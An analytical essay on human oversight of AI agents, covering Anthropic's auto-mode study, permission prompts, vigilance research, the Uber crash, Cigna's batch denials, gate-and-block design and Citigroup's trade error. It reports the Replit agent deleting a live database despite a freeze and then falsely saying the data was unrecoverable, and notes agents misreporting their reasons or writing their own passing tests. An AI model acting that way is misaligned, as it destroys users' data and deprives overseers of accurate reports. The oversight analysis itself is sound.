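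### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts by default for several groups of customers. The check, called auto mode, is a second AI model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and allows the rest. To support the change, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous request.

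Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text in one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also tested the automated check on the same commands.

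The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The check blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, sampling error on the human figure is only about two percentage points either way, so the doubts are about what the experiment measured.

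Anthropic set up the comparison and published the results itself. It sells the product and gains if customers let its agents run for longer. In his commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got past it. He also wants independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim that auto mode withstood every attempt to hijack the agent with planted instructions.

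The testers also had no files or customers at stake, and approving a destructive command in a disposable environment may be a reasonable decision. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 per cent of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Developers working on their own systems would probably refuse more than 13.6 per cent of such commands. Knowing that they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful than usual, but the low detection rate makes a large effect unlikely.

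The experiment compared responses to dangerous commands only, so a tester who refused every prompt or a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from the company's own employees, the check blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, so it probably didn't reach 89 per cent by blocking indiscriminately. In the same round of tests, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

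Anthropic's most quoted evidence of fatigue is weaker than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. These figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. Anthropic says only that it swapped in the command "partway through each session" and doesn't report whether it chose the position at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have had different tasks or habits from those who saw it early.

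Even if the dangerous command appeared at a random position, the early and late groups could still differ, because only testers with long sessions reach a fiftieth prompt. If testers had a fixed amount of time, those who approved every prompt immediately would get through more prompts than those who read each one, so hasty testers would dominate the late group even if nobody's attention had declined. Anthropic could check this by taking only the testers who answered more than 50 prompts and comparing those who met the dangerous command early with those who met it late. Habituation is still a likely explanation and fits what developers say about themselves, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the drop it caused.

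None of these weaknesses easily explains a gap of 75 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that people who click through a stream of permission prompts for somebody else's project miss most of the clearly dangerous commands, but it is much weaker evidence about a developer who reads each request before it affects her own live system. Anthropic made the same distinction in its earlier post, where it called the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who already approves every action carefully.

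### An experiment that counted wrong refusals

An independent experiment measured both kinds of mistake. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were required for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond anything the user had asked for.

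The 34 participants who reviewed each action separately refused 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions and approved 94.1 per cent of the required ones. On average, each participant wrongly approved 2.8 actions and wrongly refused 0.65, so roughly one refusal in seven blocked an action the user had wanted.

These participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, but their task was easier. They should have refused more than a third of the actions, so refusing never became unusual. Each request described the action in plain language and included the recipient or the amount. The participants had only 18 requests to review and no other work to do.

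The two studies also counted different things as errors. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that few people would mind. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call raises the refusal rate for unrequested actions to about 68 per cent. Even so, 12 participants let the assistant read the user's bank transactions, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

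Another 35 participants set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, although rules like these should reduce the number of questions and let people decide while calm. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group without rules. Yan describes a gap between expressing a preference and committing to it. The participants may also have felt that setting rules had already protected them, though the experiment didn't test this. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people for the group with rules, and the rules determined which requests each participant saw.

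### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, taking sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database. In total, 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions contained harm at or above that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. Manual approval did worse at every severity level tested.

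These are shares of flagged sessions, and the number of flags can differ between the two modes for reasons unrelated to harm. Suppose both modes have the same number of sessions, and in each mode 63 sessions contain serious harm and are all flagged. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate is 6.3 per cent. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those run longer and give more chances for false alarms, the rate is 2.4 per cent, even though the harm is equal. Comparing the modes would require the harm per session, or better still per action, across all sessions.

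Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so users also chose their mode. Anthropic had advised them not to treat auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Developers who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for work in which a mistake does production-level harm.

A person may not have seen the harmful command in a manual session either. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody had to confirm, which would be an argument against standing permissions but little evidence about human judgement. The comparison therefore adds little to the experiment, because it is equally consistent with auto mode being safer and with riskier work staying under manual approval.

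### Why people reject more plans than single actions

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them. An approval rate alone proves little, but the difference between these figures needs explaining.

Anthropic says that people scrutinise a plan more closely than prompts to approve individual actions, and there are reasons to believe this. A plan comes at a natural pause, before the developer has turned to other work, and one plan replaces dozens of prompts. It also concerns her own goal, which she understands better than the effects of a shell command. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, compared with 34 per cent who did so over a risky or destructive command.

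The same finding also supports another explanation, that plans need changing more often. A plan contains many choices, and one bad choice is enough for a person to reject it. If she objects to 3 per cent of single actions, and a plan contains 16 independent choices of similar quality, the chance that she objects to at least one of them is 1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 39 per cent. She could read plans no more carefully than prompts and still produce both of Anthropic's figures. Real choices aren't independent and a plan isn't a bundle of commands, but the calculation shows that the gap could arise with little extra scrutiny. Developers also often reject a plan in order to add to it, and may send back a sound one because they have just remembered another requirement.

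Both explanations are probably partly right. The 39 per cent shows that users don't approve everything, so plan approval is less of a reflex than the prompts seem to be, but it doesn't show that users catch dangerous plans. To test that, someone would have to plant errors in plans, as Anthropic did with single commands. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers when the agent had followed a process that looked reasonable, which gives some reason for caution.

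### An alert that demanded an answer

If people approve by reflex, an obvious remedy is to make approval take more effort. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this on a drug interaction much like the one in the clinic example, between warfarin and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) such as ibuprofen. When a hospital clinician ordered both, the ordering software showed an alert.

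The trial randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two versions of an alert. The control group got a commercial alert that required no response. The other group had to respond to theirs, and according to the registry entry that Veeva reproduces, a prescriber who wanted to override it had to pause and enter a reason. The trial ran from August 2006 to December 2007. The desired outcome was that the clinician didn't reorder the drug that had triggered the alert.

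That happened after 25 per cent of the alerts that demanded an answer (114 of 464) and 28 per cent of the passive ones (154 of 560). The odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the new alert, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16. The trial therefore rules out a dramatic improvement, but it can't rule out that the new alert cut those odds by nearly a third or doubled them. Some of the repeated orders may have been justified, since a doctor can decide that a patient needs both drugs, but that should apply equally to both groups.

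The clinicians in this trial had written the orders themselves, and people may defend their own orders more stubbornly than an AI's. Still, the result counts against assuming that people will think carefully because they have to respond. Typing a reason can become as automatic as clicking yes, and the alert didn't give clinicians an easier way to treat the patient's pain without the NSAID.

### Signing denials in bulk

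Batch approval can reach a scale at which no one can read the items. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a process called PxDx at the US health insurer Cigna. According to internal documents and former employees, software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, called a medical director, who signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

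Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 121,000 claims. Each month the company sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many claims they had cleared.

The letters to patients nevertheless presented the decisions as a doctor's judgement. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one signed by a medical director, in which Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test as "not medically necessary". The test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and the company paid only after an outside reviewer found the test justified, seven months after it was done.

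If this account is right, the doctors were in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because the denials needed a signature. But nobody could evaluate a claim in 1.2 seconds without seeing the file, so their approval of the denials was nominal. The speed doesn't show how many denials were wrong, since the list may have sorted many claims correctly. The doctors had no way to find out, and few patients would have told them, because Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent would appeal.

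Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created the process to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the claim that doctors could reject claims without examining them was "incorrect". It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care. In a press statement that July, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx covered a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Cigna's account is partly compatible with the reporting, since the software may well have paid matching claims faster while doctors signed denials of the others without reading them. ProPublica couldn't establish how many claims fell into each group.

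Patients have sued Cigna in California over the process. In its answer to their complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' insurance claims broke federal benefits law. The judge has dismissed some of the patients' legal claims, and neither side's account has been tested at trial. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides asked the court to set 29 October 2026 as the date for the patients' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

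## Watching an AI work and stepping in

In monitor-and-respond, the AI doesn't wait for an answer, so the person's speed matters in a way that it doesn't when the work stops until she acts. Suppose the clinic's AI answers patients and orders their medicines by itself while the doctor follows the orders on a screen. If it starts choosing the wrong antibiotic, four stretches of time pass before she has stopped it:

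- until a signal appears, such as a line on her screen or a call from the pharmacist
- until she notices the signal, which may have to wait while she examines a patient
- until she understands that the drug is dangerous for this patient, and that the AI may be ordering it for others too
- until her action takes effect, because she has to find the right control and the software has to halt an AI that may be halfway through a step

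The AI keeps working until the person watching it steps in. If it takes 20 actions a minute and the person steps in three minutes after the first wrong action, it will have taken 60 more.

The best way to shorten the three minutes depends on where the time goes. Suppose the signal takes 30 seconds to appear, the doctor needs 90 seconds to notice it and 45 to understand it, and the AI stops 15 seconds after that. An instant stop button would prevent only 5 of the 60 actions, while an alarm that cut the noticing time to 10 seconds would prevent about 27. But if the orders reached her screen only once an hour, neither change would help much, and neither would a more attentive doctor.

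An AI that works twice as fast takes 120 actions in the same three minutes. At the original speed, the doctor would have to complete her whole response in 15 seconds to let no more than five actions through, which is hardly enough time to read the order, let alone the patient's record. Beyond a certain speed, a person watching can limit how long a mistake goes on but can't prevent the first harm.

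### How much the doctor can still undo

The harm from sixty extra actions depends on whether anyone can reverse them. If the pharmacy takes 20 minutes to prepare each order, stepping in after three minutes protects every patient, though the clinic has to cancel 61 orders. If the AI is sending emails instead, stepping in after three minutes still leaves 61 wrong emails in other people's inboxes.

Monitoring therefore protects the case at hand only if someone can complete the whole response while the action can still be undone. An email normally can't be undone once it is sent. The clinic could create time to step in by holding every outgoing message for five minutes, but this would slow replies.

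Some actions become harder to undo as the AI builds on them. If it wrongly cancels one patient's appointment and gives the slot to another, the doctor can restore the first appointment only by taking the slot away from the second patient. A stop button doesn't reverse what the AI has already done, so a clinic that relies on monitoring also needs a record of the AI's actions and a way to undo them.

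Nobody can reverse the disclosure of private information, however soon they find out. In a 2026 case involving OpenAI, there was unauthorised access on 18 June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company learned of it in August, at least 44 days later, when closing the access could only prevent further access. The dates don't show whether there was no signal for six weeks or whether there was one and nobody noticed. With a delay that long, it makes no practical difference whether shutting off access takes a minute or an hour.

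### Why attention fades

Psychologists began to study the noticing step because radar operators on long watches were missing submarines. Norman Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small, equal steps for two hours. They had to press a key when it occasionally took a double step. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15 per cent within the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. The double steps were visible to anyone paying attention, so the loss came from attention rather than eyesight.

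The watchers had nothing else to do, and a blank dial is duller than an AI agent's log. An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, is closer to the doctor's situation. Participants in a simple flight simulation had to keep a marker on target and manage fuel while an automated system monitored the instruments. They also had to catch any failures the system missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and kept changing for others.

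After about 20 minutes, the people with the steady automation caught far fewer failures than the others did. But people detected failures very efficiently when watching the instruments was their only task. This suggests that people can watch an automated system well enough for a while, but shift their attention to their other work when the system behaves consistently. Nearly everyone who supervises an AI at work has other work to do, which is usually why they use the AI.

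Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why this arrangement is awkward from the start. Designers automate a job partly because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave her the parts they couldn't automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Failures tend to happen in unusual conditions, which require more skill than routine operation. But an operator who has only been monitoring has had less practice than one who does the job herself, and she knows less about what has been happening in the plant.

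Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a machine because it decides faster or better than a person, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them by working each one out herself. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The clinic's doctor is in this position if the AI places an order every three seconds.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Much of their concern is with operators losing skill slowly over months or years, but an operator can also be unprepared because she hasn't followed the last ten minutes. Human-factors researchers call this a loss of situation awareness, meaning she no longer perceives and understands what matters in the situation.

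Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how people perform when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, until it broke down. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information about it.

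An alarm therefore solves only part of the problem. It can make the doctor look up at once, but if she hasn't been keeping track of the AI's orders, she still has to work out what it was doing and why, which may use up some of the time the alarm saved.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

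| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a bend, and Herzberg comes within an attentive driver's normal field of view |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second |
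| About 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez starts to steer |
| 0.7 seconds after impact | Vasquez brakes |

The system had detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her correctly. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't recognize that she was walking across the road. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's drivers regularly met such pedestrians and trained for them.

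Uber had also designed the system to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, to avoid violent braking at false alarms. During that second, the system checked the hazard or the driver took over, but it didn't alert her that the second had begun. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that, the system sounded an alert and slowed down gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The car was less than four metres from Herzberg when the alert sounded.

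Vasquez could not have relied on that alert, and Uber didn't expect her to. She had to see the pedestrian, Herzberg, for herself. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. In a test under the same street lighting, a police officer driving the car slowly could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. By the time Vasquez looked up, she had about a second left, and the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop.

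According to records police obtained, her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

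The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and cited research, including the flight-simulation experiment, showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Complacency fits her history better than a decline in attention within one shift, because the show was already playing when she drove onto the public road. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times. She may have learned over many uneventful trips that the car didn't need her, but nobody can tell from the trip data why she chose to watch a show.

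The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and also criticised several of Uber's arrangements:

- About five months before the crash, the company had removed the second employee from each car. That person had logged unusual events, and could also have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch.
- Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.
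- Uber switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other.
- The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan for its self-driving tests.

Volvo later ran 20 simulated versions of the crash with its own systems switched on. Automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate how well the systems would have performed. But a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that a standard car would have avoided the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

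Uber had reason to know that its drivers' attention was a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. Supervisors usually checked the recordings only after someone reported a possible violation, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's. In the last quarter of 2017, Uber had rewarded her for good performance, judged on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which shows whether a driver is watching the road.

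When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and kept Volvo's safety systems on. It also installed a camera that alerts the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The earlier arrangement had no such warning when the person monitoring the car stopped watching.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Her lawyers disputed the account of her distraction, saying she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber staff while the show was playing (Fox News, 2023). NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her plea ended the criminal case against her but did not settle how a driver and a manufacturer should share the blame for such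 a crash.

### How developers watch software agents

People who use coding agents face less danger than a test driver, and many of them hardly monitor at all. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they keep their agents under control. The developers described work of four kinds:

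- Before giving the agent a task, they set limits and standing instructions, such as a list of things that it must never delete.
- They planned the work with the agent, often splitting it into small pieces or writing the crucial lines themselves.
- While the agent worked, they could follow its log and stop it.
- Afterwards, they reviewed and corrected the result.

The third kind, monitoring in real time, was rare. Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did usually skimmed it. Some relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a run that was taking unusually long. These signs take little effort to notice but appear late, since an agent has to go wrong for a while before its run looks long.

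Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers could skip monitoring because they had split the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. If so, skipping it was sensible, because a developer who checks a small code change before merging it loses little by not watching the agent write it. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that can delete a database while it works.

Developers also found that correcting an agent halfway through a task often didn't get it back on track. One said that he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again. In the clinic example, the AI stopped 15 seconds after the doctor understood the problem, but for these developers, responding to a problem after understanding it could include redoing the whole task.

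Agents' explanations of their own actions can also be wrong. One developer estimated that 10 per cent of the time, his agent was wrong about why it had done something, and it sounded just as confident in those cases. A person who watches only the agent's commentary may not notice when the agent does something different from what it describes.

Developers did little monitoring during the run and most of their checking afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts in that later checking. Developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passed tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries and file names instead of reading everything. When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent or took agreement between two agents as confirmation.

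Passed tests are the most defensible of these shortcuts, because a test runs the code instead of relying on the agent's description of it. But a test only checks what its author thought of, and sometimes the author is the same agent. If the agent has misunderstood how the clinic calculates a dose, it may write both the wrong calculation and a test that expects the wrong answer. One developer said that if nobody is going to read the code, a person should take full responsibility for the tests, which means someone still has to read the tests carefully.

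Trusting an AI is harder to defend when the person overseeing it doesn't know the subject well. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line and they had all looked fine to him, but he didn't know Go well enough to notice many mistakes.

The developers supervised agents more closely on some work than on others. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on his knowledge of it. Another let agents run freely on prototypes that he needed only for a demonstration.

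The interviews can't show how common any of these habits are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer, and all of them used agents at least weekly. The developers also described their own behaviour, and people tend to present their working habits favourably. This makes it more believable when they admit that they rarely monitor the agents. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after a run, so the division into kinds of work partly reflects the questions.

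Agents have been working for longer at a stretch since the interviews. The Decoder reports that in data from Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted runs rose from under 25 minutes in September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early 2026. Only one run in a thousand lasts longer than that, but a developer who watched a run of that length from start to finish would still be watching well after the first half-hour, when the accuracy of Mackworth's watchers fell fastest.

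### Do more interruptions mean better monitoring?

Those figures come from a study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published in 2026. It also compared users with different amounts of experience, and found that experienced users gave Claude Code more freedom and yet interrupted it more often. The Decoder gives the rates:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved all actions automatically | About 20% | Over 40%, after about 750 sessions |
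| Work steps that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy with experience, from approving actions one at a time (propose-and-confirm) to letting the agent go ahead and stepping in when something needs correcting (monitor-and-respond). The two rates fit that interpretation, and an interruption at least shows that the user was looking at some point.

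Part of the rise in interruptions may come from users switching off the approval prompts. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, so a new user could stop an action by refusing it at the prompt. A user who had switched the prompts off could stop an action only by interrupting. If Anthropic's count leaves out refusals, interruptions would rise even among users who objected to the same number of actions as before.

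Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where the agent goes wrong more often. Users who give up on the tool never reach 750 sessions, so those who do may have been different from the start.

Even if people really did step in more often, that wouldn't show that they catch more mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes in 100 steps. A user who interrupts nine steps, three of them mistaken, catches 30 per cent of the mistakes. Another user who interrupts only five steps, all of them mistaken, catches 50 per cent and is the better monitor.

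Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that its staff are getting better results while needing to intervene less. This is plausible, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections. But people who had stopped paying attention would also intervene less, and the higher success rate doesn't rule that out, because an agent can do damage while completing its task.

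The two trends are compatible because one compares users by experience and counts interruptions per step, while the other follows a company's staff over time and counts interventions per session. But if these counts can rise when people monitor more closely and fall when the agent works better, neither measures how well people are watching. The figures also date from before auto mode became the default for several groups of Claude Code customers, so the share of sessions that run without a human approving each action has probably grown since.

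Researchers could get a better measure by planting errors in a running agent's work and recording how many the user stops and how many more actions the agent takes before she steps in.

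## Checkpoints that stop the work

A person monitoring an AI can stop its work only if she notices a problem. In gate-and-block, the software stops the work at a set point whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, so the wrong antibiotic doesn't reach the patient even if the doctor is at lunch. How much protection this gives depends on where the gate is, who can open it and how easily.

### Soft and hard blocks

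A soft block is a warning that the person who receives it can override alone, while a hard block is a stop that she can't override alone. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on a trading error at Citigroup makes the same distinction. When a trade crossed a limit in the bank's order system, an individual trader could override a soft block but not a hard one.

Whether a block is hard or soft depends on who can lift it, not on how much effort that takes. If a doctor has to tick three boxes and type a paragraph, but can then prescribe the drug without anyone else's agreement, the block is soft. If only a pharmacist can lift it, the block is hard for the doctor, even if the pharmacist needs just one click.

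Hospitals use the terms less consistently. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert. But *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term for any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on. By that definition, a box asking "Are you complying with the law?" is a hard stop even though anyone can click yes, so a hospital may say it has hard stops when doctors can click past all of them.

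Doctors often click past soft blocks. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an earlier finding that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of these overrides were probably correct, because many of the alerts weren't clinically relevant, but irrelevant alerts also encourage doctors to dismiss alerts out of habit.

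Both definitions assume that a person receives the block. If the clinic's AI places the order, the prescribing software may return the warning to the AI. If the AI can dismiss the warning, it can get past a soft block without anyone seeing it. To have a human checkpoint, the clinic must send the warning to the doctor or use a block that the AI cannot lift.

### Three kinds of hard block

Hard blocks differ in how the work can continue after the stop:

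- Some blocks can't be lifted by anyone during the work. Citigroup's order system cancelled any order for a single stock above $2 billion, and nobody on the trading desk could let it through. A hospital can get a similar effect by removing a test from its ordering menu. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found that clinicians ordered fewer laboratory tests in every study that tried this.
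- A second named person can lift others. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a doctor who must consult a pharmacist or a medical specialist before an order can go ahead.
- Others lift when someone supplies evidence. The clinic's software might hold an antibiotic order until the laboratory has entered a recent blood-clotting result, and a software company might hold a code change until it passes a set of tests.

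A limit that nobody can lift has to be high enough to let all legitimate work through, so it will miss smaller errors. It is also fixed only during the work, because someone can change it beforehand. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders changed a size limit in a price-quoting system about 985 times without the firm's required approval. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but a limit that traders can raise themselves is in effect a soft block.

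A block that a second person can lift works only if that person is available and judges the case for herself. When lifting the block depends on evidence instead, the system must get that evidence from a source other than the person or AI it has stopped. If the doctor can type in the clotting result herself, she can lift the block alone. An AI agent that writes the tests its own code must pass can in effect do the same.

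### The Replit deletion

Many people who use AI agents try to create a checkpoint by writing an instruction, such as "ask me before you change anything". In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the code. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live company database despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

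Lemkin told the agent to work by propose-and-confirm and to observe a freeze. But the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database, so both protections depended on it following instructions. Instructions make a forbidden action less likely, whereas a gate enforced by the system makes the action fail even if the agent attempts it.

Replit or Lemkin could have enforced the freeze by giving the agent a copy of the database to work on, or read-only access to the live one. The agent could still have issued a command to delete everything, but the live database would have rejected it. Lemkin could then have made an exception from his own account, using a password the agent didn't have.

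The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. The engineer Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover.

Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's own posts. SFist (2025) reports that these include screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and ignored a directive to show all proposed changes first. These messages are poor evidence of why the agent deleted the database, since agents can be wrong about their own reasons. The lesson about gates doesn't depend on the cause, because the agent was able to delete the data at any time, whatever its instructions said.

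### Citigroup's trade of 2 May 2022

A Citigroup trader typed a number into the wrong field, and a huge mistaken order reached the market even though the software enforced its hard limits exactly as the bank had set them. No AI was involved, and a conventional trading algorithm carried out the order it received.

Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, investigated. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader worked for the bank's London trading firm and wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of the value in dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

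The trader did check the total, but in a field that had stopped working. The field normally multiplied the number of units by the price. That morning its data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all". The system didn't require the trader to scroll down first, and the trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click without reading the whole list.

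One soft block, with a limit of $100 million, did apply to the whole basket. Its warning was at the bottom of the list and showed only that the basket's value "cannot be found", because the software lacked the market data to calculate it.

The two hard blocks applied to individual stocks, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares. They cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. The remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader saw this total in a final confirmation and clicked OK.

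| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by the two hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader confirmed | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by the next system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

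The FCA also says that controls stopped $255 billion of orders in total before the algorithm began. That total includes the $248 billion that the hard blocks cancelled and another seven orders worth $7 billion. The next system rejected those seven because data were missing and some markets were closed for a holiday, so they are not evidence that the bank's size limits worked.

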